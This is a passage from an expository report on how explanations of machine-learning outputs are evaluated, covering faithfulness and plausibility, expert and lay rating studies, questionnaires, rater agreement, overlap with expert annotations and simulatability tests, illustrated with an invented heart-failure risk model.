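# How explanations of AI outputs are evaluated: human judgement, proxy measures, published knowledge and guidelines

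## What is being judged, and the four families of evaluation

Explainable AI is a branch of machine-learning research that develops ways to explain models' outputs. It mainly studies models such as deep neural networks, whose millions of learned parameters people cannot interpret as reasons. An explanation is an account of why a model gave a particular output, and it comes either from the model itself or from a separate procedure called an explanation method. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, trace the demand for explanations to incompleteness. A designer cannot list every situation in which a system might fail, or every form of discrimination it should avoid, so people ask for the reasons behind its outputs and check those. Doshi-Velez and Kim see no need for explanations where mistakes do little harm or where people already trust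 a system after long use, and they give sorting mail by postal code as an example.

Explanations can be wrong, and two explanation methods can give conflicting accounts of the same output. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) notes from earlier experiments that people tend to accept a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation. A bad explanation may therefore do more harm than none, and researchers have had to work out how to test explanations as well as models.

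### Kinds of explanation

The explanation for a model that works on tables of patient data is often a ranking of the input features. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory to divide a model's output among the features. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model that imitates the complex one near a single case, and takes the features' contributions from the simple model. The number either method gives a feature is called its attribution.

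Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Cardiac Imaging*, apply SHAP and LIME to a model that separates people who have had a heart attack from people who have not. They use SHAP for a global explanation, which covers the model's behaviour in general. Across all the patients, SHAP ranked high cholesterol, male sex and body mass index highest among the features that pushed the model towards "heart attack", while height pushed it the other way. They use LIME for a local explanation, which covers one output, in this case a 74% probability that a particular person had had a heart attack. High cholesterol and being male raised that probability, and a body mass index of 21.29 and the absence of diabetes lowered it.

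Explanations for image models are usually heatmaps, which show attributions as colours over the image. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) builds a heatmap from the network's last convolutional layer, which still carries information about where things are in the image, and colours the regions that influenced the output.

A written reason is one or more sentences of ordinary language, such as "The lesion looks malignant because its margin is spiky." A language model can write one about its own answer, and engineers can attach a separate text generator to another model.

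Visual explanations are the most common kind in medical imaging. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 371 studies from 2017 to 2024, of which 305 relied on explanation methods applied after a model is trained. Of these, 163 used visual methods such as Grad-CAM, 111 used feature attributions such as SHAP, and only seven used text. The last figure is probably out of date, since the review's coverage ends just as language models were entering this kind of work.

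### Faithfulness and plausibility

People can judge an explanation by whether it matches what the model did and by whether it matches what they know about the task. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) name these two qualities in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper on language-processing models. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. Medical authors mostly use "plausibility" to mean agreement with what clinicians expect or know. An explanation that fits a clinician's expectations will usually convince that clinician, so the two senses rarely lead to different judgements.

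It is easy to build a system whose explanations are plausible but not faithful. Engineers could collect explanations that people wrote for a set of decisions and train a text generator to imitate them. The generator would produce reasons that sound right, but nothing would tie them to the model whose decisions they accompany. Jacovi and Goldberg use this case, and they think this combination may be the worst one when something serious depends on the explanation. In their example, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual grounds. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, also warns, six years later, that an explanation can be fluent, coherent and persuasive and still miss the computations that influenced the output.

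Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers cannot measure faithfulness by asking people to judge an explanation. A person who could tell whether the explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Answer keys that people write in advance do not help either, because they record what the model should have done, and a faithful explanation has to describe how the model reached its answer even when that answer is wrong.

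The argument also applies to experiments in which people work better with explanations than without. They give the example of a system that highlights random content words in a text whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would trust the highlights that looked sensible, doubt the others and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. Usefulness is therefore a third property, and good results on it are not evidence of faithfulness.

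The argument omits one exception. An engineer who writes a small, transparent model knows its weights and can check an explanation against them. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, lists comparison with a transparent model such as logistic regression among the common ways to evaluate explanation methods. But a method that works on a transparent model may not work on a deep network, where people need the explanation.

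For a deep network nobody has the answer key, and researchers infer faithfulness from behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg found the same few assumptions underneath the tests in use:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently must then be unfaithful.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Explanations of the two decisions should then be similar too.
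- Some parts of an input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent. Heatmaps need this one.

None of these assumptions is obviously true. Two students can reach the same answer by different routes, and two features can matter only in combination, as when a drug is dangerous only to patients with weak kidneys. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves decline to endorse the assumption of independent contributions. Different tests rely on different assumptions, so their results can vary across tasks and models. For this reason, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

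Demanding perfect faithfulness also makes little sense. An explanation only approximates the computation it describes, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it goes wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted researchers to stop collecting such counterexamples and ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs.

When an explanation seems implausible because it clashes with medical knowledge, the fault may lie with the model, which relied on something irrelevant, or with the explanation method, which misdescribed a sound model. Salih and colleagues reprint a Grad-CAM map for a model that outlines heart muscle in a scan. The highlighted area extended outside the muscle, and they conclude that the model was responding to motion artefact, a distortion caused by movement during the scan. They may well be right, but their conclusion assumes that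 the map is faithful. A method that highlighted the wrong area could produce the same map from a model that did not respond to the artefact.

A heatmap that highlights the muscle is no more reliable. The model may have used the muscle, or it may have used the artefact and the explanation method highlighted the muscle anyway. Dembinsky and colleagues set out the four combinations of a sound or flawed model with a sound or flawed method, and find only one in which a viewer who judges by the heatmap's appearance reaches the right conclusion. Arguably there is a second, since a viewer who sees an odd heatmap and blames the model will sometimes be right, but that viewer can't tell from the heatmap whether they are. These mistakes may lead a hospital to drop a model that works, or to keep a bad one with more confidence than before.

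### From three kinds of test to four families

Most classifications of these tests go back to Doshi-Velez and Kim. They complained that evaluation in the field relied largely on the principle that "you'll know it when you see it", and they proposed sorting tests chiefly by how closely each resembles real use.

In application-grounded evaluation, people do the real task. If a system is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors diagnose patients with it, and the researcher measures whether the explanations help them catch more errors or discover new facts. If a system gives homework hints, the researcher measures how well students do on a later test. The researcher may shorten the task or use only part of it so that more experts will take part. Doshi-Velez and Kim also ask for a demanding baseline, which is how much people gain from another human's explanations. These experiments are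 slow and expensive, but they test the system on its intended task.

Human-grounded evaluation, in their sense, still uses human participants but simplifies the task so that lay people can do it. Participants might pick the better of two explanations. They might predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, whether or not that output is correct. Or they might see the output as well and say what would have to change for the model to give a different one. This suits general questions, such as which form of explanation people understand best under severe time pressure.

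In functionally grounded evaluation, the researcher computes a formal property as a proxy for the quality of an explanation, without running experiments on people. She might show, for example, that her model is sparser than competing models, meaning that it uses fewer features. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this approach most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the property matters, but they also allow it for immature methods and for cases where human experiments would be unethical. They described the choice of proxies for different real applications as an open problem.

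Later authors kept the terms but changed their meanings. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* connects human-grounded evaluation with the need for explanations that are useful to people, and functionally grounded evaluation with the need for explanations that accurately reflect the model. The terms then classify the properties that tests measure rather than the tests themselves, and the two classifications do not match. For example, sparsity is a valid functionally grounded measure in the 2017 sense, but a sparse explanation can be entirely unfaithful to the model.

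Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues (2024), in *A review of evaluation approaches for explainable AI with applications in cardiology*, made a different change. They call evaluation human-grounded when lay people judge the explanation and application-grounded when domain experts do. If a cardiologist marks the better of two heatmaps without diagnosing a patient, the test is human-grounded by the 2017 criterion, because the task is simplified, but application-grounded by the 2024 criterion, because she is an expert. If patients use an app's explanations to decide whether to call a doctor, the test is application-grounded by the 2017 criterion, because the task is real, but human-grounded by the 2024 criterion, because they are lay people. In a medical review, "application-grounded" therefore does not necessarily mean that anyone tested the explanations in clinical work.

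The same review added two categories because cardiac researchers used methods that the older scheme did not cover. In literature-grounded evaluation, researchers compare an explanation with published findings. For example, if SHAP ranks diabetes high in a model of heart failure, they look for earlier studies that link the two. Salih and colleagues consider this close to expert judgement, since the publications record what experts have found. In guideline-grounded evaluation, researchers follow a written set of criteria, which usually combines expert judgement with proxy measures.

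The resulting scheme is practical but a little untidy, because its categories are defined in different ways. Human judgement and proxy measures differ in whether a person does the judging, the literature category is defined by the standard of comparison, and guidelines combine the other approaches. An evaluation can therefore belong to more than one category, as when a cardiologist checks the literature before she marks a heatmap.

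This report groups evaluations into four families. Human-grounded evaluation means any evaluation in which people, lay or expert, judge or use explanations in a real or simplified task. Dembinsky and colleagues also include both lay people and experts under this term. Proxy-grounded evaluation means a computed measure with no human judge, which Doshi-Velez and Kim called functionally grounded. Literature-grounded and guideline-grounded evaluation keep the meanings that Salih and colleagues gave them.

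### How often researchers evaluate explanations

Salih and colleagues searched four databases in August 2023 and found 213 cardiac studies that used an explanation method. Ninety-two of them (43%) did not evaluate the explanations. Seventy-nine compared the explanations with published literature, 27 used proxy measures and 23 used experts. These figures add up to 221 because eight studies fall into two groups. The review's text gives 11% for both proxies and experts, which is correct for experts, but 27 out of 213 is 12.7%. The review defines guideline-grounded evaluation but gives no count for it.

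Of the 121 studies that did some evaluation, about two thirds used the literature. This was easy to do, since a paper typically qualified by citing earlier publications that supported its explanations. The test was also easy to pass, and only one study reported explanations that contradicted earlier findings. Salih and colleagues attribute the rarity of expert evaluation to the specialists' time it takes. Only three of the 23 studies that used experts stated how many years of experience the experts had.

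In cancer imaging, Fotopoulos and colleagues found some validation of the explanations in 193 of their 371 studies and none in the other 178 (48%). Experts or other users validated the explanations in 104 studies, and 74 studies combined several approaches, most often expert feedback with some other check. Ten relied on quantitative metrics and eight on agreement with clinical or biological knowledge, with some overlap between the groups. The ten studies that used metrics are weaker evidence than they appear, because most of the metrics tested the model's predictions rather than its explanations. Researchers validated explanations in 77% of mammography studies and 72% of ultrasound studies, but in only 45% of CT studies and 43% of MRI studies.

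Agreement with existing knowledge was the most common test in cardiology and the least common in cancer imaging. It would be unwise to read much into this contrast, because some of it must come from how the two groups classified studies. Salih and colleagues accepted citations of earlier work as evaluation. Fotopoulos and colleagues based their categories on what the studies reported, and counted expert feedback even when it was not labelled as validation. The share of studies with no evaluation depends less on such choices, and was a little under half in both fields.

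Timo Speith of the University of Bayreuth went through 160 publications and found nearly 250 properties that researchers had proposed for evaluating explainable AI. He presented this preliminary result in a talk whose abstract appears in *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly's report on a research seminar held in spring 2025. Many of the properties overlap or are synonyms. Faithfulness, for example, is also called "fidelity" and "correctness". Dembinsky and colleagues gathered metrics that need no human judge from 362 publications and sorted them into 41 groups by how they work. Speith suggests that evaluators should pay more attention to what they are measuring, because a person can understand an explanation without understanding the output, and can understand one output without understanding the model.

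### A worked example

An invented model, simple enough to check by hand, will serve to compare the tests. It estimates the risk that a patient with heart failure will die within a year, and it uses four yes-or-no features. The first is a low ejection fraction, which means that the heart's main chamber pumps out too small a share of its blood with each beat. The second is age over 75. The third is raised creatinine, a sign in the blood that the kidneys are working poorly. The fourth is a hospital code, which marks patients from one particular hospital. Each feature counts as 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not:

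risk = 0.05 + 0.40 × (low ejection fraction) + 0.10 × (age over 75) + 0.10 × (raised creatinine) + 0.30 × (hospital code)

One patient has all four features, so the model's output is 0.05 + 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.95. Two explanation methods, X and Y, each produce a set of attributions for this output.

| Feature | Weight in the model | Explanation X | Explanation Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low ejection fraction | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
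| Age over 75 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Raised creatinine | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Hospital code | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

Explanation Y reports the model's real weights. Explanation X hides the hospital code.

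## Experts and lay people rating explanations

In a rating study, a clinician reads explanations of a model's outputs and gives her opinion of them. She does not normally see the model's weights, so she cannot check which of two explanations is accurate. Rating studies are comparatively cheap to run because she does not have to treat a patient or predict the model's next output, as she would in the tests covered in the next section.

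### How a rating study works

The researcher starts by choosing cases. For the heart-failure model, she might take 20 patients, drawn at random or by a rule fixed in advance. If she picks only patients for whom the model was right and the medical picture was clear, any explanation that lists the usual risk factors will look good. She also needs some cases where the model was wrong, since that is when a clinician most needs to notice a problem.

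Including explanations known to be bad also helps, because it gives a baseline for ratings of the real ones. Tajgardoon (2019) did this with a model that predicts severe complications, including death, in patients with pneumonia. Three physicians reviewed the explanations feature by feature, alongside the patient's data. They were told to disagree with a feature if it pointed the wrong way or if its weight was too large or too small. A majority of the physicians agreed with 78% of the features in the actual explanations, but also with 52% of the features in fabricated ones.

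Lay people can judge whether an explanation is clear, but most cannot judge, for example, whether a medical explanation should include raised creatinine. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) add in *Metrics for Explainable AI* that researchers should not judge the explanations of a system they built.

Before showing raters an explanation, the researcher gives them the patient's data and the model's output and asks which features they expect to matter. Mohseni and Ragan (2018), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, contrast this with asking people to review an existing explanation. Reviewers can compare several methods directly. They can also correct an explanation, and the size of the correction measures how bad it was. But seeing an explanation may influence how they judge the case. Recording raters' reasons beforehand avoids that bias,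 and researchers can reuse those reasons to judge any other method on the same cases.

The researcher then shows the explanations in random order, without naming the methods that produced them, and the raters fill in a form. She calculates how much the raters agree. If they disagree widely, their average rating gives little information about the explanation.

### What the raters judge

Salih and colleagues list criteria that researchers have proposed for these forms. The next section covers one of them, simulatability. The table gives the usual meaning of each of the others, with a sample question for the heart-failure model.

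| Criterion | Meaning | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | The explanation has few parts and is easy to grasp | Could you repeat this explanation to a colleague after reading it once? |
| Complexity | How much information the explanation holds and how long it takes to understand | How much effort did you need to work out what the explanation meant? |
| Rated completeness | The explanation tells readers all they need | Is there anything else you would need to know before you used this risk estimate? |
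| Plausibility | The explanation agrees with what readers expect or know | Are these the reasons you would have given for this patient's risk? |
| Clinical relevance | The explanation agrees with physicians' opinions and supports their decisions | Does this explanation bear on what you would do for this patient? |

Salih and colleagues define simplicity in an unusual way. They connect it with familiar, everyday tasks in which anyone can tell a good explanation from a bad one, which makes it a property of the task rather than the explanation. Recognising a cat in a photograph would qualify and estimating the risk of death from heart failure would not, whatever the explanations looked like. In the usual sense, a one-line explanation of a heart-failure risk can be simple, while a photograph of a cat with forty highlighted patches is not. Their definition is useful for identifying when lay people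 are competent to judge. But anyone who reads that an explanation scored well on "simplicity" should check which sense the researchers meant.

Complexity can also mean the time a person needs to understand the explanation, the amount of information in it, or whether it consists of a few strong features. An explanation can be complex in only some of these senses. A heatmap, for example, holds thousands of values, yet a radiologist understands it at a glance. Researchers can time the reader and count the features, so they need ratings only for perceived effort.

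Under the cardiac review's demanding definition, a complete explanation covers the limits of the data, the model, the explanation method and its limitations, the evaluation metrics and how to interpret the results. A ranking of four features falls far short of this. In practice, raters judge completeness by what they know to be missing. This is a weakness because a clinician who does not know that the heart-failure model uses a hospital code has no reason to call explanation X incomplete.

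Plausibility and clinical relevance overlap heavily, and many raters will answer both questions the same way. They differ when an explanation is sensible but gives the clinician nothing to act on. For example, age over 75 is a plausible reason for a high risk, but a clinician can't treat it. Raised creatinine is equally plausible and may affect which drugs the clinician prescribes. To separate the two criteria, a researcher has to ask raters explicitly about decisions.

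Most lists of criteria come from researchers' reading and their own experience. Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI*, surveyed a wider group in a Delphi study, where the organisers revise the questions after each round. They invited 135 people and 39 took part. Most were clinicians and developers, and the rest were psychologists, philosophers, lawyers and other theorists. Participants rated the importance of proposed attributes from 1 to 7, and an attribute reached the second round only if more than 70% of them gave it at least 5. In that round they also chose between two explanations for each of two medical cases and picked their reasons from the same list of attributes. Many participants objected to a single definition of an explanation, because the definition depends on who needs the explanation and why. The same objection applies to average ratings, because the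 mean score from a panel of nurses and software engineers may not reflect the views of either group.

A single question about overall satisfaction is a poor substitute for separate criteria. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) studied explanations that describe what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Ratings of feasibility (whether a person could realistically make the change), trustworthiness and completeness predicted satisfaction well. Complexity was largely independent of satisfaction, so a satisfaction rating gives little indication of how complex the explanation was.

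### Questionnaires

Researchers who write their own questions cannot easily compare their results with those of others, so several groups have published standard questionnaires. CLIX-M, a checklist for clinical use described in a later section, has its own rating scales.

Hoffman and colleagues offer two questionnaires for different raters. Independent researchers or domain experts fill in the goodness checklist, and can do so without using the system. Its seven yes-or-no items cover whether the explanation helps the reader understand how the system works, is satisfying, is detailed enough, is complete enough, helps the reader use the system, and shows how accurate and how trustworthy the system is. Users fill in the satisfaction scale after working with the system, rating eight items from 1 to 5. These items cover nearly the same questions and add one about whether the explanation is useful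 for the user's goals. The two questionnaires can give different results because an explanation that looks good to an outside judge may still not help a user with a particular task.

The evidence for the satisfaction scale is rather thin. Hoffman and colleagues showed a nine-item draft to 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers and asked whether each item was essential, useful or unnecessary. On an index of these answers that runs from −1 to 1, the averages for different professional groups lay between 0.43 and 0.60; the threshold they cite is 0.50. They dropped one item, about irrelevant details, which many people had found confusing. People who gave high marks on one of the remaining items tended to give them on the rest (Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of this consistency, was 0.86).

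They then tested whether the scale separates good explanations from bad ones. Eight students and junior researchers rated explanations of how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes and how phones give directions. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference, but with so few raters it was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The averages also cannot come from the published scale, whose eight items score at most 5 each, or 40 in total. A more serious limitation is that the bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. People can notice these faults and still fail to notice that a detailed, well-written explanation is false.

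*Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Holzinger, Carrington and Müller, 2019) presents the System Causability Scale, adapted from the System Usability Scale, a well-established questionnaire for software. It measures "causability", defined as how well an explanation gives a particular user causal understanding in a particular setting. Users rate ten statements, such as "I found the explanations helped me to understand causality" and "I did not find inconsistencies between explanations", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50.

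A doctor from the Ottawa Hospital tried the scale on the Framingham Risk Tool, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of coronary artery disease from features such as age, cholesterol and blood pressure. The ratings added up to 43, for a score of 0.86. This example shows how to calculate the score, but one doctor's opinion of one familiar tool is no evidence that the scale works. Several of the statements concern the software more than the explanation, such as whether the user could change the level of detail and whether the explanation arrived in good time.

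The lowest possible causability score is 0.20, and neutral answers throughout give 0.60. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), which used the scale with experts and lay people, treats 0.68 as an average response. Holzinger and colleagues give that figure only for the older usability scale, where the average is 68 out of 100, and the two scales convert answers into scores differently. A usability score of 68 corresponds to a mean answer of about 3.7 out of 5, once the negatively worded items are reversed, while a causability score of 0.68 corresponds to a mean answer of 3.4. A researcher who uses 0.68 as the benchmark will therefore call some explanations average when users' answers were only slightly positive.

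Holzinger and colleagues also acknowledge that on all scales of this type, the answers have an order, but the step from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" may not be the same size as the step from "neutral" to "agree". Adding up the numbers assumes that the steps are equal. Reporting how many people gave each answer to each item avoids this assumption and takes little extra space. Translation can also change what the items mean. For their Italian version, described in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025) had the text translated in both directions and interviewed users about it.

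Larger samples are easier to recruit from lay people than from experts. Vancompernolle Vromman, Vande Kerckhove and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Well-Being Prediction From Lifestyle Data*, showed 1,252 people an AI assessment of well-being, with one of five kinds of explanation or with none. Every kind raised satisfaction. Visual and interactive explanations had the largest estimated effects, at about 0.91 each, followed by text at 0.85, numbers at 0.78 and a comparison with the rest of the population at 0.22. The model was linear, so the researchers could read each feature's contribution directly from the model's weights. The study is good evidence about how to present an explanation to the public, but it does not show whether the same people would have been less satisfied with a false one.

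People can be satisfied with an explanation without understanding it, and a questionnaire can show only what they believe they have understood. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, 2025) treats satisfaction and comprehension as separate goals of evaluation.

### Agreement between raters

Suppose that two cardiologists judge 20 explanations and either accept or reject each one.

| | Second cardiologist accepts | Second cardiologist rejects | Total |
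|---|---|---|---|
| First cardiologist accepts | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| First cardiologist rejects | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 15 | 5 | 20 |

They agree on 14 of the 20, so their raw agreement is 70%. But each of them accepts 75% of the explanations, and two people who accept that many at random will often agree by luck. The chance that both accept is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, and the chance that both reject is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. Together that makes 0.625. Cohen's kappa compares the agreement beyond this level with the most that was possible:

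kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.20

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The cardiologists' agreement is much closer to chance than it appears from the 70%.

Kappa falls when one answer dominates, even if raw agreement stays the same. If the cardiologists had both accepted seven explanations and both rejected seven, and had split on the other six as before, raw agreement would still be 70% but kappa would be 0.40. A low kappa may therefore partly reflect a set of mostly good explanations, so researchers should publish the whole table. Here the table confirms that agreement is poor. The study is meant to collect rejections, and the second cardiologist rejected only two of the five explanations that the first one rejected.

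The choice of raters can change the measured agreement considerably. In Tajgardoon's pneumonia study, kappa was 0.87 for one pair of physicians, but 0.49 and 0.33 for the pairs that included the third physician. With only two reviewers, the study could have reported either modest or excellent agreement, depending on which two took part.

Some disagreement among experts comes from the rating form. Experts who judge features one at a time may have different combinations in mind. In *T-FIX* (2025), experts checked a language model's ratings of written explanations (a later section covers language models as raters). They objected when the model rated statements about a high temperature and fast breathing separately, because the diagnostic criterion for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, requires several signs together. Raters could point out such combinations if the form also asked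 about the explanation as a whole.

### Measuring overlap with experts' annotations

If experts have recorded their own reasons, researchers can calculate plausibility instead of asking people to rate it. For medical images, an expert outlines the area that shows the disease, and a computer compares the outline with the heatmap. Because a heatmap gives every pixel a value, someone must choose the cut-off above which pixels count as highlighted.

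Intersection over union is the usual measure of how closely the region a method highlights matches the region an expert outlines. It is the area in both regions divided by the area in at least one of them. If the expert outlines 100 pixels, the method highlights 150, and 60 are in both, the union is 100 + 150 − 60 = 190 pixels and the score is 60/190, or about 0.32. Precision and recall show where the two regions differ. Precision is the share of the highlighted area that the expert also marked, here 60/150 = 0.40. Recall is the share of the expert's area that the method found, here 60/100 = 0.60.

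Hit rate, a more lenient measure, is the share of images in which the most strongly highlighted pixel falls inside the expert's outline. It needs no cut-off, but it ignores the rest of the heatmap and depends on the size of the target. If an enlarged heart fills 30% of an image, a pixel chosen at random will fall inside it 30% of the time.

Mohseni and Ragan used precision and recall to evaluate LIME's explanations of an image classifier on everyday photographs. Ten non-experts outlined the part of each of 100 images that mattered most for recognising the object. The researchers merged the outlines into a weighted map and compared it with LIME's explanations. Precision was 0.39 and recall was 0.58. Mohseni and Ragan attributed the low precision to irrelevant regions that LIME highlighted, such as patches outside the cat in a photograph of a cat. However, the classifier may have used these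 regions even though they are irrelevant to a person.

In medical images, the targets are smaller and fewer people can mark them. The best-known benchmark is CheXlocalize, which Saporta and colleagues published in 2022. Radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, and the researchers used intersection over union and hit rate to compare the outlines with heatmaps from seven methods. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings, which showed how closely experts agree. Grad-CAM generally performed best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was widest for findings that were small or had complex shapes. The human comparison is the most valuable part of the design because even experts don't match each other perfectly, so we need their scores to tell whether a heatmap's overlap is poor.

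*SHAMSUL* (2023) compared the regions LIME highlighted with expert annotations, also on chest X-rays. In the best match for lung opacity, LIME highlighted the right part of the lung but covered more of it than the expert had outlined. In the best match for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, it left part of the expert's outline uncovered. Both mismatches lower the intersection over union score, which does not distinguish between them, although a clinician might mind the omission more than the excess. Since these were the best matches, they give little indication of LIME's typical performance.

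For tables of patient data, researchers can compare the list an explanation method produces with one written by physicians. Kumarakulasinghe, Blomberg and colleagues (2020) did this for LIME in *Evaluating Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations on Clinical Machine Learning Classification Models*. According to Salih and colleagues, they calculated the percentage of explanations that physicians accepted and the percentage overlap between LIME's explanations and the physicians' own. The second measure is stricter, because a physician can easily accept a list that she would not have written herself.

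For the heart-failure patient, the overlap measure scores explanation X above explanation Y, even though Y reports the model's real weights. A clinician asked for the three main reasons for the high risk would probably name the low ejection fraction, age and raised creatinine. X ranks these three at the top, so the overlap is 3 out of 3. Y has the ejection fraction first and the hospital code second, with age and creatinine tied for third place, so at most 2 out of 3 match. Clinicians would probably also rate X higher on a form, because they would find it more plausible and more relevant to treatment, and they could not tell from it that something was missing.

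### Expert panels, blinding and larger samples

The 23 cardiac studies that used experts are a fair sample of how researchers carry out such ratings in practice. Most left out the experts' years of experience. Salih and colleagues write that most also left out the number of experts, but their table gives it for 12 of the 23. Four of those 12 used a single expert, the median was two, and only one study had more than five. That study, by Pičulin and colleagues, asked 13 medical experts with an average of 16 years' experience to judge SHAP explanations for a model of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease that thickens the heart muscle. One of the experts who rated alone had 40 years' experience, but researchers need at least two raters to measure agreement.

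The explanations fully matched what the experts expected in 11 studies and partly matched in the other 12. None conflicted with their expectations. Salih and colleagues suspect that the agreement is partly due to the diseases studied. Heart failure has many contributing causes, so two quite different explanations can both contain recognised risk factors. Experts who see an explanation before forming their own view may also find it easy to agree with, and researchers may be less keen to publish a study in which experts rejected the explanations.

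Salih and colleagues recommend blinding, in which experts state their own explanations and expectations before they learn what the method produced. One of the 23 studies, by Kukar and colleagues, came close to this. Four physicians scored regions of the heart muscle in scans, and the researchers compared the scores with the attributes that their model used. Blinding should reduce experts' tendency to agree with the method, and it requires little beyond their time. However, if a model has picked up a real sign of disease that physicians do not yet know, none of them will have written it down, so a correct explanation could be rated poorly. A sensible design would let the experts revise their opinion after seeing the explanation and would report both ratings.

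Larger panels are feasible. In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (2026), 15 nurses and 15 other clinicians each completed eight structured assessments of how well they understood SHAP values and how useful they found them. Adding raters makes the average depend less on one person's habits and shows how much experts differ, but it does not make up for a shortage of cases. If a panel accepts 15 of 20 explanations, the acceptance rate for similar cases could plausibly lie between about 56% and 94%, even if the panel was unanimous every time.

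Neither remedy would improve explanation Y's rating. Clinicians who wrote down their reasons in advance would not think of the hospital code, so blinding would if anything strengthen the case for X. Thirty clinicians would prefer X just as two would, and the researcher would report the preference with more confidence. An open question on the form, such as "Does anything here worry you about the model?", would probably help more. A clinician who marks Y as implausible and asks why the hospital matters has found the model's real fault, but if the researcher reports only the average rating, her response will just lower Y's score, even though Y revealed the fault.

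## Testing whether explanations help people predict or decide

Clinicians who rate explanation X above explanation Y would still predict the heart-failure model's output less accurately with X. For a new patient who is over 75 and has the hospital code, but neither of the other two features, the model gives a risk of 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.45. A clinician who has studied Y and knows that the model starts from 0.05 would predict 0.45. A clinician who has studied X would add 0.25 for age and nothing for the hospital code, and predict 0.30.

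People can rate an explanation highly even if it doesn't enable them to do anything new. Vancompernolle Vromman and colleagues call their well-being experiment application-grounded, but they measured people's satisfaction, not whether they did anything better. To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers have to give people a task they can get wrong.

### Predicting the model's output

In forward simulation, a person sees a new case and predicts the model's output, as the clinicians did above. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees a case, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the output after a stated change to the case. For the patient with all four features and a risk of 0.95, the researcher might ask what the model would output if the patient came from a different hospital. A reader of Y correctly answers 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65. A reader of X answers 0.95, because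 X gives the hospital code no weight.

Both tests measure simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the model's outputs after seeing explanations. The score is a difference:

effect of explanations = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them

Suppose a clinician predicts for 40 patients whether the model will put the risk above 50%. She is right about 26 patients without explanations (65%) and 31 with them (77.5%), so the explanations raise her accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. We would learn little about the explanations from the 77.5% alone, because she can guess many of the model's outputs from her medical knowledge.

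In a forward test, the explanation must not reveal the output that people are asked to predict. In the worked example, the attributions in X and Y each add up to 0.90. Anyone who sees either explanation for a case can add 0.05 and get the model's output of 0.95, even though X is false. Researchers therefore have to explain one set of cases and ask people to predict the model's outputs for another.

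Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, were the first to build this and several other safeguards into one experiment. They name three earlier studies that asked people about the same cases the explanations covered. They recruited 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics and collected 2,166 predictions about two kinds of model. One kind classified film review excerpts as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

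In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new cases without looking back. They studied the same examples again with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they predicted outputs for altered cases, first without and then with an explanation of the original output. Hase and Bansal chose cases so that the model was right in half of them. A student who just worked out the correct label would therefore match the model only half the time. Students had to answer every question, because a method whose explanations apply to only a few cases would look better than it is if they could skip the others.

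The experiment compared LIME with four other methods. Anchor gives a rule, such as a word whose presence makes the same output very likely. Prototype shows the most similar known case, Decision Boundary shows a series of edits that ends in a different output, and Composite combines the other four methods. The table gives the students' accuracy without explanations and the change, in percentage points, when they had them. Each column for a kind of data combines both tests, and each column for a test combines both kinds of data.

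| | Film reviews | Personal records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
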